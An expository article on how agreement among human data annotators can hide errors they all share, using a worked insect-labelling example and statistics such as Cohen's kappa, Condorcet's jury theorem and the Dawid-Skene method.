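# Shared knowledge ceilings in teams of human annotators

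## What a shared ceiling is and how annotation is normally checked

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw material. For example, a person might mark a product review as positive or negative, or type the name of the animal in a photograph. Machine-learning models learn from these labels, and researchers score finished models against them, so a wrong label can harm both training and evaluation. Because people make mistakes, many projects have annotators check one another, mainly by comparing their labels and looking more closely at items on which two people disagree.

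A shared ceiling is a limit of knowledge common to the whole annotator pool, meaning everyone who labels items, reviews labels or settles disputes. An item lies beyond the ceiling if nobody in the pool has the knowledge to tell a right label for it from a wrong one. When all the members give such an item the same wrong label, comparing their answers does not reveal the error.

### The steps of an ordinary project

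In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) collected the recommended practices for annotation projects and read 591 papers that introduced text datasets to see how many followed them. Of these, 314 reported human annotation or validation.

In the recommended sequence, the project leads first write guidelines that explain what each label means and how to choose between similar ones. They try the guidelines on a small batch, revise them, and train the annotators. Two or more annotators then label each item independently, and the leads compute an agreement statistic, which measures how often annotators gave the same item the same label. Where the labels differ, the project chooses one by majority vote or by passing the item to a senior annotator, a step called adjudication. A reviewer may also check some or all of the finished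 labels. The leads can mix in gold items, whose answers they fixed beforehand (often by asking an expert), to find annotators who need retraining. A batch that falls short goes back for correction, and the cycle starts again.

Published papers report much less than this.

| Check | Share of publications reporting it |
|---|---|
| Agreement statistic | 52% |
| Separate validation step | 41% |
| Pilot study | 22% |
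| Annotator training | 18% |
| Error rate estimated for the final dataset | 18% |
| Gold items | 9% |
| Adjudication by majority vote | 34% |
| Adjudication by manual curation | 14% |
| Adjudication method unclear or missing | 46% |

The figures come from Klie and colleagues. The three adjudication rows count only publications to which adjudication applies, so their base differs from that of the other rows. All the shares reflect only what was reported, and a team may well have trained its annotators without mentioning it. But the sample leans towards popular datasets from the main language-processing conferences, which probably had better quality control than most. Even so, Klie and colleagues rated about 30% of the projects as subpar.

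The ranking matters more here than the exact values. The most common check compares members of the pool with one another, while gold items, which can bring an expert's knowledge into the project, rank near the bottom. The 41% for validation is more encouraging, since experts did this work more often than any other group. But the survey counted as an expert anyone who annotated because of domain knowledge or prior experience with the task, and someone with years of experience may still not know a fact that the rest of the pool doesn't know either.

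### How an item beyond the ceiling gets through

In an invented project, three annotators name the insects in garden photographs. One photograph shows a German wasp, which looks very similar to a common wasp. People usually tell the two species apart by the black marks on the face. Neither the annotators nor the project lead knows that there are two species.

The guidelines describe a black-and-yellow insect with a narrow waist and call it a "common wasp". Training teaches the annotators to apply that description consistently. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-study in which better and more intensive training was associated with higher agreement, but here it would raise agreement on the wrong name. All three annotators, working independently, type "common wasp", so the agreement statistic counts the photograph as a success. The adjudicator has no disagreement to resolve, and some curation tools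 merge unanimous items automatically, so the adjudicator never opens them. If the lead happens to inspect this photograph in a final review, the lead also identifies the insect as a common wasp.

Gold items do not help if their answers come from the same pool of annotators. If the lead had picked this photograph as a gold item, its answer would have been "common wasp", and a newcomer who recognised the German wasp would have failed the test. The newcomer would also score badly in projects that measure each annotator's distance from the majority vote, another method in the survey. Some 9% of the publications reported discarding items on which annotators disagreed. This can make matters worse, because it removes contested photographs but keeps the wasp photograph, which the annotators mislabelled the same way.

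One entomologist at almost any of these steps would have changed the outcome. The website of Label Studio, a labelling tool, recommends having a subject expert check the answers to the gold items, because agreement figures cannot reveal a misunderstanding that the whole team shares.

Annotators who lack the same knowledge do not always agree, though. If the guidelines had listed both species without explaining the difference, the annotators would have had to guess, and their guesses would have differed on some photographs. The adjudicator would have noticed the disagreement, but an adjudicator who knew no more than the annotators could only have picked one of the guesses. The error stays hidden only if the annotators lack the knowledge and share a reason to give the same answer, such as a familiar name, a misleading resemblance or a line in the guidelines.

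### Cohen's kappa

The agreement statistic that projects quote most often belongs to a family that starts with Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. It measures agreement between two annotators and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both annotators gave the same label, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

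Suppose two of the insect annotators sort 100 photographs into common wasps and hoverflies (harmless flies with similar colours). Each uses "common wasp" 60 times and "hoverfly" 40 times. They give the same label to 96 photographs, so $p_o$ is 0.96. By chance they would both choose "common wasp" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the photographs and both choose "hoverfly" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so $p_e$ is 0.52. Kappa is 0.44 / 0.48, or about 0.92. On a much-quoted scale, anything above 0.8 is "almost perfect", although Klie and colleagues point out that the scale's boundaries are arbitrary.

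Now suppose that 20 of the photographs that both annotators labelled "common wasp" show German wasps. Kappa is still 0.92, because the formula doesn't use the true species, but each annotator's accuracy can be no higher than 80%. The correction for chance doesn't help, because it assumes that the two people label at random and independently of each other. Two people misled by the same resemblance will agree far more often than that, and the extra agreement is counted as reliability.

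Related statistics extend the idea to larger teams (Fleiss' kappa) or to datasets with missing labels (Krippendorff's alpha), but they too compare annotators only with one another. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports on annotators who looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches, although the task and guidelines were the same, and the paper traces the variation largely to which annotators were on the team. The high figure shows that those annotators read arguments alike, but alpha doesn't measure whether they read them correctly.

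Methodologists have long distinguished reliability (annotators apply a scheme consistently) from validity (the labels capture what they should). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, adds that homogeneous groups of experts may agree strongly while amplifying the biases they share. So expertise alone does not remove a shared ceiling, and experts who all trained in the same place may only have a higher one.

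### What a shared ceiling is not

"Shared ceiling" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers mostly write about correlated or systematic annotator error. Practitioners describe the problem in plain words. For example, HumanSignal, an annotation-software company, warns that non-experts "can agree confidently and be wrong in the same direction". Several other annotation problems look similar but need different remedies.

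A random slip is a mistake the annotator could have avoided, for example by reading a sentence to the end. A colleague is unlikely to make the same slip on the same item, so a second label will usually expose the error, and the annotator will often correct it on a second look. But when an item is beyond the annotator's knowledge ceiling, they can recheck it repeatedly and still give the same answer.

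Annotators who may have all the knowledge they need can still read ambiguous guidelines in two ways, which usually shows up as disagreement. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators sorted 120 contributions to discussions by type, and one used the category "synthesis and reframing" 36 times while the other used it 16 times. The paper attributes this difference to the category scheme, which seems right, and clearer definitions might well reduce the disagreement. But they would not help with the German wasp unless the person writing them first learned that it exists.

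A shared ceiling comes from what annotators have in common, so it can be present even when they agree perfectly. Work on annotation usually uses "ceiling" differently, for a supposed limit on models: if two humans agree only 80% of the time, no model can be expected to do better. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses the word in a related sense, for the limit that disagreement between annotators places on attainable accuracy.

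The supposed limit on models is also wrong as a general rule. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, used a professional literature search service to look for the origin of the claim and found papers that assert it but none that establish it. They also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between the human annotators.

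Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to explain how this can happen. Two simulated annotators, who labelled with some randomness, each labelled half of a 1,000-item training set, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model had learned the tendency behind the labels and always chose the more likely answer, so it avoided the annotators' randomness. Its advantage shrank, and in some settings disappeared, when the annotators relied on information that the model did not have. *Why2Speak* still states that an automatic labeller cannot exceed the reliability of its scheme, alongside results in which the classifier agreed with one annotator at a kappa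 of 0.46 and the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.23 (leaving out items marked "none").

The simulations are not reassuring about shared ceilings, however. In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators opposite biases, one too ready to say yes and the other too ready to say no, and the model settled on a compromise between them. If both annotators had leaned the same way, their biases would not have offset each other, and the model would have learned the shared bias. "Performance" in these studies also means agreement with human labels, so a model that had learned from its annotators to call every German wasp a common wasp would score very well.

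One remaining objection is that many annotation tasks have no right answer to miss. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argues that projects manufacture "ground truth", the set of labels they treat as correct, through their choice of annotators, instructions and voting rules. It also argues that the field treats disagreement as noise when it often reflects real differences between people. In studies it cites, annotators were more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group, and men's judgments of street safety did not reflect the risks women experience.

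The objection is sound for tasks of this kind. If a team of men agrees that a street feels safe, it has left out people who would have answered differently, but it has not made the insect team's mistake. The remedy is to ask a wider range of people and keep their differing answers, since no single answer is correct. A shared ceiling arises only where an answer can be right or wrong, as with the wasp, which belongs to one species whatever the three annotators decide.

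A single task can involve both kinds of question. Klie and colleagues observe that even when an item has no single true label, it is often much easier to decide that a particular label is incorrect. For instance, whether a teenager's message is offensive may be open to dispute, but what its slang means to the people who use it is largely a matter of fact, and a pool of older annotators could all agree on the wrong meaning.

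## How far agreement can overstate accuracy

A hypothetical project shows how far agreement can exceed accuracy. Three annotators sort 1,000 insect photographs into wasps and other insects, and half of the photographs show wasps. The annotators know enough to label 900 of them, and on these each annotator is right 98% of the time and makes errors independently of the others. The other 100 are beyond the team's shared knowledge ceiling. Fifty show hornet moths, which mimic hornets (a kind of wasp), and fifty show velvet ants, which are wasps whose wingless females most people mistake for ants. On these 100, each annotator is wrong 95% of the time.

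Any two of the annotators can expect these results:

| | 900 photographs within the pool's knowledge | 100 beyond the ceiling | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 864.36 | 0.25 | 864.61 |
| Both wrong | 0.36 | 90.25 | 90.61 |
| One right, one wrong | 35.28 | 9.50 | 44.78 |

With only two labels to choose from, two wrong answers always match. The pair therefore agrees whenever both are right or both are wrong:

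$$0.9 \times (0.98^2 + 0.02^2) + 0.1 \times (0.95^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.955$$

Agreement is 95.5%. Both labels are equally common, so chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.955 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.91. Most project leads would be pleased with that kappa, but each annotator's accuracy is only 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.887, or 88.7%.

A majority vote of the three does slightly better, with an overall accuracy of 90.0%. It is right on 99.9% of the 900 photographs, because it fails there only if two people slip on the same one. On the other 100 it is right less than 1% of the time. Voting therefore removes nearly all the slips but almost none of the shared errors.

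### What the same figures suggest if errors are independent

The project lead sees the agreement but not the accuracy. Suppose the lead assumes that the annotators are equally good, better than chance, and wrong independently of one another. If each has accuracy $a$, two of them agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Setting this equal to the observed agreement $A$ and solving gives

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2} = 0.977$$

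The lead would conclude that each annotator is right 97.7% of the time and a majority of three 99.8% of the time. The lead would therefore expect about two wrong labels in the finished set of 1,000, when there are about 100.

The algebra itself is sound. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, proved that three classifiers (programs that assign labels) reveal their exact error rates through their agreement alone, if their errors are independent and they do better than chance. They also wrote down what happens without independence. For a two-label task, with $e_i$ and $e_j$ as the two error rates and $e_{ij}$ as the rate at which both are wrong together,

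$$A = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}$$

The average error rate therefore equals half the disagreement rate plus the joint error rate. In the wasp project, that is 2.2% plus 9.1%, or 11.3%. The lead can measure the 2.2% but not the 9.1%, and would estimate the joint error rate at about 0.05% by assuming that errors are independent.

Analyzing these labels alone cannot expose the mistake. With three annotators and two labels, each photograph produces either a unanimous result or a two-to-one split. In the example, 93.3% of the photographs are unanimous, and three independent annotators with 97.7% accuracy would also be unanimous on 93.3%, so the two situations produce the same data.

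In the general case, three classifiers give four agreement rates (one for each pair and one for the trio), which are too few to determine the seven unknown error rates, counting the joint ones. Platanios and colleagues choose, among all the solutions that fit, the one in which errors depend on each other least. This is reasonable if nothing else is known, but in the wasp project it again gives an error rate of 2.3%.

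### An upper limit on accuracy

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out how much agreement shows about annotators' accuracy when nobody can look up the right answers. They needed some estimate of that accuracy because they wanted to know whether a machine-learning model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its test data.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that annotators are positively correlated: if one annotator is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right about it as about items in general. For $K$ annotators, with $P(\ell_i = \ell_j)$ standing for how often annotators $i$ and $j$ give the same label, the theorem states that

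$$\text{average accuracy} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

In other words, average accuracy is at most the square root of average agreement.

The proof starts from the fact that two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right, since they may also agree on a wrong label. Because of the positive correlation, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, so their agreement is at least that product. This also holds when an annotator is paired with themselves, because that agreement is 1. Averaged over all pairs, including these self-pairs, the products equal the square of the average accuracy, so that square cannot exceed the average agreement. Taking square roots gives the limit, which is that average accuracy is at most the square root of average agreement.

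The assumption holds in the wasp project, where an annotator is right on 88.7% of all photographs and on 97.5% of those a given colleague gets right. With three annotators, the formula gives a limit of 98.5%, which is a little loose because it counts each person's perfect agreement with themselves. Xu and colleagues also use a version without these self-pairs. It is an approximation in general, but it holds exactly when all annotators are equally accurate, as they are here. It gives a limit of $\sqrt{0.955}$, or 97.7%.

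The lead's estimate under independence was also 97.7%. This match is expected because the proof leaves out two quantities, the agreement on wrong labels and any correlation beyond independence. Both are negligible when errors are independent and rare, so the accuracy is just below the limit. Assuming independent errors therefore gives an estimate close to the highest accuracy that the agreement permits.

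A similar limit holds without the correlation assumption. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2013) applies a formula by Smyth to people who mark objects in images pixel by pixel. When annotators split over a yes-or-no question, one group is wrong, so the average error is at least the average share of annotators in the smaller group. In the wasp project, 6.7% of photographs split the team two against one. The smaller group is a third of the team, so the average error is at least 2.2%, the same half-disagreement as before, and accuracy is at most 97.8%. The true error rate is five times this minimum.

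### Why agreement sets no lower limit

When two people label the same photograph differently, at least one of them is wrong, but when they agree, both may still be wrong. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the error rate, but agreement doesn't limit how high that rate can be. If annotators had learned the two labels the wrong way round, they would agree exactly as often, but their accuracy would fall from 88.7% to 11.3%.

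That mistake is unlikely, and a lead would probably notice it. A less artificial example changes only the number of photographs beyond the ceiling and keeps the annotators' behaviour the same.

| Share of photographs beyond the ceiling | Agreement | Kappa | Accuracy inferred from independent errors | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.1% | 0.92 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 0.91 | 97.7% | 88.7% |
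| 20% | 95.0% | 0.90 | 97.4% | 79.4% |
| 30% | 94.4% | 0.89 | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 0.87 | 96.5% | 51.5% |

Every additional 100 photographs beyond the ceiling lowers accuracy by 9.3 percentage points but agreement by only about half a point. A team lead who saw kappa fall from 0.92 to 0.89 might attribute it to fatigue, although nearly a third of the labels would by then be wrong.

How far agreement overstates accuracy depends on how strongly the annotators tend toward the same wrong answer. If they guessed at random on the photographs beyond the ceiling, they would agree on only half of them, and measured agreement would fall much faster.

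### Scoring a model against the pool's labels

Xu and colleagues give a lower limit on true accuracy for models rather than annotators. Researchers usually score a model by how often it matches the combined human label, such as the majority vote. By Theorem 3, the model's true accuracy is at least as high as this score if, on the items where the human label is wrong, the model gives the right label at least as often as any particular wrong one.

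The model's agreement score counts items where the model and the human label are both right, plus items where the model repeats a human mistake. Its true accuracy also counts the items where both are right, but adds the items where the model corrects a human mistake instead of those where it repeats one. Under the condition, the model corrects human mistakes at least as often as it repeats them, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement score.

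The paper calls the condition "rather mild" because even a random guesser satisfies it, picking the right label as often as any single wrong one. The same is true of a model that has learned nothing about the disputed items, but a model trained on the pool's own labels may have learned the pool's mistakes. If the pool labelled velvet ants as "other insects" in the training data, the model will do far worse than a guesser on velvet ants in the test set.

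Suppose such a model is right on 98% of the 900 familiar photographs, like the annotators, and always repeats the pool's error on the other 100. The majority label is wrong on about 100 photographs, nearly all of them beyond the ceiling. Where the majority label is wrong, the model gives the right answer about 1% of the time and repeats the mistake about 99% of the time, so the condition fails badly. The model matches the majority label on 98.0% of photographs, which would be a minimum for its accuracy if the theorem applied, but its true accuracy is 88.2%.

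The paper's test for a "superhuman" model compares this supposed minimum with the maximum for the annotators. Here the minimum is 98.0% and the maximum is 97.7%, so the model would pass with a large enough test set, even though it is slightly less accurate than the average annotator, who is right 88.7% of the time.

Xu and colleagues checked their two assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, labelled 100 computer-generated images by the most common colour and another 100 by the most common shape. Both assumptions held. Annotators were right on 83.6% of the colour images overall and on 85.0% of those that another annotator got right. The figures for shapes were 54.2% and 58.6%. The weaker of two models was right on 57.9% of the shape images where the human vote was wrong.

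These results are fair evidence for tasks of that kind, but the workers only had to judge which of several colours or shapes was most common among 20 to 40 objects. They could miscount, but they didn't lack any knowledge the task required. The models had also trained on separately generated images, so they could not learn the workers' mistakes.

The paper then applies the method to real datasets that have no independent answers. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, a model called SemBERT matched the human labels 91.9% of the time, against an estimated maximum of 87.9% for the average annotator. The method gives 99.99% confidence that the model outperforms the average annotator. That figure accounts for chance variation in the sample but presumes that the two assumptions hold, so it cannot rule out that the model learned errors the annotators share.

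In a numerical example in an appendix to the paper, one annotator is right on 60% of the items that the other gets wrong. With two labels, 50% or more satisfies the condition, and agreement would then be a minimum for accuracy. The corresponding figure in the wasp project is 20%. The paper warns that its assumptions may fail, for instance if annotators collude, and recommends collecting some true labels to check. Annotators with a shared ceiling can produce the same pattern as colluders without communicating.

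### Easy items, hard items and test sets

In an older model, from *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) assume that all annotators give the same label to an easy item, but that each in effect flips a coin on a hard one. Some of the coin flips match by luck, so the items on which everyone agrees include an unknown number of hard ones. The paper calls these hard items noise because their labels are arbitrary.

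In this model, annotators agree on all the easy items and agree on the hard ones only by chance. If each label is as common among easy items as among hard ones, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, estimates the share of easy items. A kappa of 0.8, which might be read as "good agreement", then means that about 20% of the items are hard.

In the paper's main example, two annotators label 1,000 items and disagree on 100, with a kappa of 0.8. If both annotators flip coins on hard items, they agree on about half of them, so 100 disagreements suggest about 200 hard items, 100 of which are among the 900 agreed ones. That makes about 11% of the agreed items noise, and allowing for chance, the share could be as high as 13.8% (with 95% confidence). To be equally confident that at least 95% of the agreed items were clean, the project could have at most 33 disagreements, or a kappa of 0.93.

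A dataset with a low kappa can also contain good data. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa may be only about 0.64, but the unanimous items contain at most 5% noise, because five annotators guessing at random between two labels rarely all pick the same one.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman conclude that researchers should score algorithms only on the test items that annotators agreed on, and should publish an estimate of the noise that remains. Two equally good algorithms will differ by luck on items with arbitrary labels. With 125 such items among 900, one could get as many as 35 more correct answers than the other, or 3.9 percentage points, without being any better, so a smaller lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

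This is good advice when annotators are unsure, and the paper has some evidence that they often are. People who had marked metaphors in a text withdrew some of their markings when asked again four to eight weeks later. But an annotator who is convinced that a velvet ant (a kind of wasp) is an ant has no doubt to resolve, so the model counts such an item as easy.

In the wasp project, the 45 disagreements would suggest about 45 hidden coin flips among the 955 agreed photographs, or 4.7% noise (roughly 6.5% at the 95% confidence level). Half of all coin flips are right, so a researcher would expect about 22 wrong labels, but there are 91. Kappa's estimate of the share of easy items, 91%, is close to the 90% that the pool can really label, but this is a coincidence, since kappa is still 0.89 in the table above when the pool can label only 70%.

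Keeping only the photographs the annotators agreed on hardly helps either. This removes 45 photographs, 35 of which the annotators knew enough to label correctly, and keeps 90 of the 100 beyond the ceiling.

These errors are worse for a test set than coin flips because they all favour the same kind of model. A model that identified every insect correctly would score 90.5% on the agreed photographs. A model with the pool's two misconceptions and no other faults would score 99.9%. By the paper's method, luck could explain a gap of about 2.6 points, so a researcher would take the gap of 9.4 points as solid evidence that the worse model was better. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a related result by Reidsma and Carletta that random labelling errors tend to make a classifier look worse than it is, but that a classifier looks better than it is if it overuses the same label as an annotator.

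### When agreement does track accuracy

Average error is half the disagreement plus the joint error, so agreement and accuracy rise together as long as the joint error stays roughly constant, which is often a fair assumption within a single project. If the wasp annotators took more care and halved their rate of slips to 1%, agreement would rise from 95.5% to 97.3% and accuracy from 88.7% to 89.6%. The lead could reasonably take the higher agreement as a sign of better work, but still couldn't use it to judge the labels on the velvet ants. Comparing agreement between two pools or datasets is riskier because their joint errors may differ.

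When each item has one right answer, low agreement puts an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy. If two annotators agree on only 70% of items in a two-label task, their average accuracy cannot be above 85%, whatever the cause of the disagreement.

Agreement is also better evidence of accuracy when the annotators or classifiers rely on different information. Platanios and colleagues estimated accuracies to within a few percentage points on two real datasets without using any correct labels. One dataset came from a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities and foods. One of its classifiers uses spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city), and another uses the surrounding words (a name that follows "mayor of" may be one too). A name that misleads the first classifier is not especially likely to mislead the second. Three annotators who learned about insects from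 the same school books, however, may make the same mistakes.

Across the simulations by Richie and colleagues, the model tended to score higher when annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.48). This does not show that agreement tracks accuracy, because the score measured only the model's agreement with those same annotators.

On some subjects, the shared belief is the right answer. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) developed a method for anthropologists who interview people about their culture without knowing the answers or which informants are well informed. The method estimates both at once from the pattern of agreement. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key of a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most. The method depends on informants answering separately and on a single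 set of answers underlying what they say.

Its examples include names for ethnic groups and the medicinal uses of plants. If nearly everyone in a village independently reports that people take a certain leaf for fever, then that is the local use of the leaf. But the informants could all be wrong about whether it lowers a fever and still agree just as closely.

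## Why more annotators and more internal review leave shared errors in place

Adding a few annotators to a team of three, or having the team check its labels again, reduces slips. Neither step would correct many of the labels on the wasp project's 100 difficult photographs.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for larger teams dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his result in modern form. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

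Each annotator in the wasp project labels 88.7% of the photographs correctly, well above one half. The table compares the number of wrong labels Condorcet's theorem predicts with the number the project would actually get.

| Annotators voting on each photograph | Wrong labels in 1,000 if errors were independent | Wrong labels in the wasp project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 113 |
| 3 | 35 | 100 |
| 5 | 12 | 100 |
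| 11 | fewer than 1 | 100 |

Voting removes only the slips. On the 100 difficult photographs, the theorem works in reverse, and adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Each annotator is right 5% of the time, a majority of three is right 0.7% of the time, and a majority of five is right 0.1% of the time.

The independence assumption fails here even if the annotators never meet, because something else may influence all of them and lead them to the same mistakes. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room, as causes that can affect everyone's votes. In the wasp project, an annotator is wrong on 11.3% of all photographs, but on about 95% of those that two colleagues have already mislabelled.

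### When everyone judges from the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how a common cause affects Condorcet's jury theorem. In a courtroom, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the votes only through a single body of evidence that all the jurors share. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, the hair can mislead the twelfth juror as easily as the first. Condorcet's theorem would suit a jury whose members each inspected the crime scene from a different angle and found a separate clue.

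Dietrich and List still assume independence, but only among jurors who interpret the same evidence. They define the "ideal" vote as the one the best possible interpreter of that evidence would cast, and assume each juror is more likely than not to match it. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote approaches 1, so the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual misreadings but does not make the evidence any less likely to be misleading.

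In the wasp project, the chain runs from the true species to the insect's appearance in the photograph, and then to the annotators' labels. The best possible interpreter of a photograph would be an entomologist, who might well recognise a velvet ant as a wasp, but the annotators lack that knowledge and are misled by the insect's appearance. To apply the theorem, the "evidence" therefore has to include the beliefs about insects that the annotators all share, and the ideal vote becomes the best that anyone could do with those beliefs. For 90% of the photographs, this evidence is not misleading, so the majority's accuracy approaches 90% rather than 100% as the lead hires more annotators.

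The encyclopedia's more general theorem gives the same limit without an ideal interpreter. A very large group is right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and right half the time if the members can only guess. If the annotators had guessed at random on the 100 difficult photographs, the limit would have been 95%.

Condorcet's conclusion depends on voters being both independent and usually right on the same set of questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* why defining the voting problem more carefully rarely meets both conditions. The annotators are usually right across all 1,000 photographs, but their errors coincide. Restricting the problem to the velvet ants makes their errors independent, but on those photographs they are nearly always wrong.

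Unanimity provides less reassurance than one might expect, too. Dietrich and List also calculated how confident an observer should be after every juror has voted "guilty". If jurors are equally good at interpreting every body of evidence, the probability of guilt after a unanimous vote approaches

$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-r}{r} \times \dfrac{1-p_0}{p_1}}$$

as the jury grows. Here $r$ is the probability of guilt before the vote, $p_1$ is the probability that the evidence points the right way when the defendant is guilty, and $p_0$ is the same probability when the defendant is innocent. For the wasp project, "guilty" becomes "wasp". Half of the photographs show wasps, and appearances are honest for 90% of the wasps and 90% of the other insects, so the formula gives 0.9. A lead who needed to be 95% sure of each label could not get there with any number of unanimous annotators.

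This figure assumes that the annotators follow appearances equally often on every photograph, but in the example, 98% of them follow the appearance when it is accurate and 95% when it is misleading. Three labels per photograph are far too few to detect the resulting difference in dissent. With several hundred, the lead could detect it, but would still have to find out whether the photographs with more dissent were mislabelled or just blurred.

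Copying is easier to address than shared evidence. In one model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently. A large enough group is still almost certain to be right if that probability is below $1 - 1/(2p)$, where $p$ is each voter's own accuracy. Annotators who are 88.7% accurate could therefore copy a senior colleague up to about 44% of the time. A lead can also prevent copying by having annotators work separately, but this won't correct a misconception they shared before they joined.

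### What discussion can add

Annotators who discuss an item share the information and reasoning behind their labels. This can improve the labels if one person knows something the others don't. According to the encyclopedia, discussion gives each voter access to the sources the others relied on, so a group whose members started with the same sources gains little from it. None of the three wasp annotators has heard that some female wasps have no wings, so none of them will mention it in a discussion.

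Dietrich and List's theorem also covers votes cast after a discussion. Dietrich and List (2002) note in an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, that the "body of evidence" can include everything the jurors said to one another before voting. A good discussion may make that evidence less misleading, which raises the limit. A discussion that only repeats what everyone already believed does not change the limit, but it may make the annotators more confident.

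### Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered an alternative for medical records, where observers may record a patient's condition differently and nobody knows the true answer. Annotation projects now use their method to combine labels. It alternates between two estimates, as the software documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene* sets out:

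1. Make a first guess at the true label of every item, for example from the share of votes each label received.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and estimate each annotator's error rates, such as how often an annotator types "ant" when the answer is "wasp".
3. Use the error rates to estimate the true labels again, giving more weight to annotators who appear more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

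In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is $c$, given the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from $n$ annotators, is

$$P(c \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \propto P(c) \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is how common label $c$ is, and $P(y_i \mid c)$ is how often annotator $i$ gives the label $y_i$ when the truth is $c$. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is correct only if their errors are independent once the truth is fixed, which is called conditional independence. If three annotators give the same label because they share a misconception, multiplying still counts their labels as three separate pieces of evidence.

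The method deals well with an annotator who clicks at random, because that person's labels are unrelated to the estimated truth and soon have almost no influence on it. But the method estimates the truth only from the annotators' labels. For the three wasp annotators, it estimates that each is right 97.7% of the time, the same overestimate the lead reached by assuming independent errors.

Suppose that the lead now adds an entomologist who labels all 1,000 photographs correctly. Applied to the expected pattern of labels, the method settles on these estimates:

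| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each original annotator | 88.7% | 97.7% |
| Entomologist | 100% | 90.2% |

The entomologist disagrees with the consensus on about 100 photographs, and the method counts most of these disagreements as the entomologist's errors. On about 15 photographs, one of the original annotators agrees with the entomologist, which splits the vote two against two. The method chooses the other two annotators' label because it rates the entomologist lowest. The finished dataset still has about 100 wrong labels, as many as before the lead hired the entomologist.

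### Evidence from diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. They often want to measure the accuracy of several diagnostic tests without a "gold standard", a reference result good enough to treat as the truth. They use the same kind of model, called a latent class model, with patients in place of photographs and tests in place of annotators. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas for the estimates from three tests. They found the estimates reasonable under conditional independence, but wrote that the estimates "clearly have no basis when it fails".

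In some studies, researchers had a gold standard to compare with the model's estimates. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes two such comparisons. One involved three hearing tests given to 666 people. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a low or failing grade, and the researchers checked their answers against the registrar's records.

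| | Real cases missed, according to the gold standard | Real cases missed, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| "Did you ever receive a grade of 'D' or 'F'?" | 26.2% | 2.1% |
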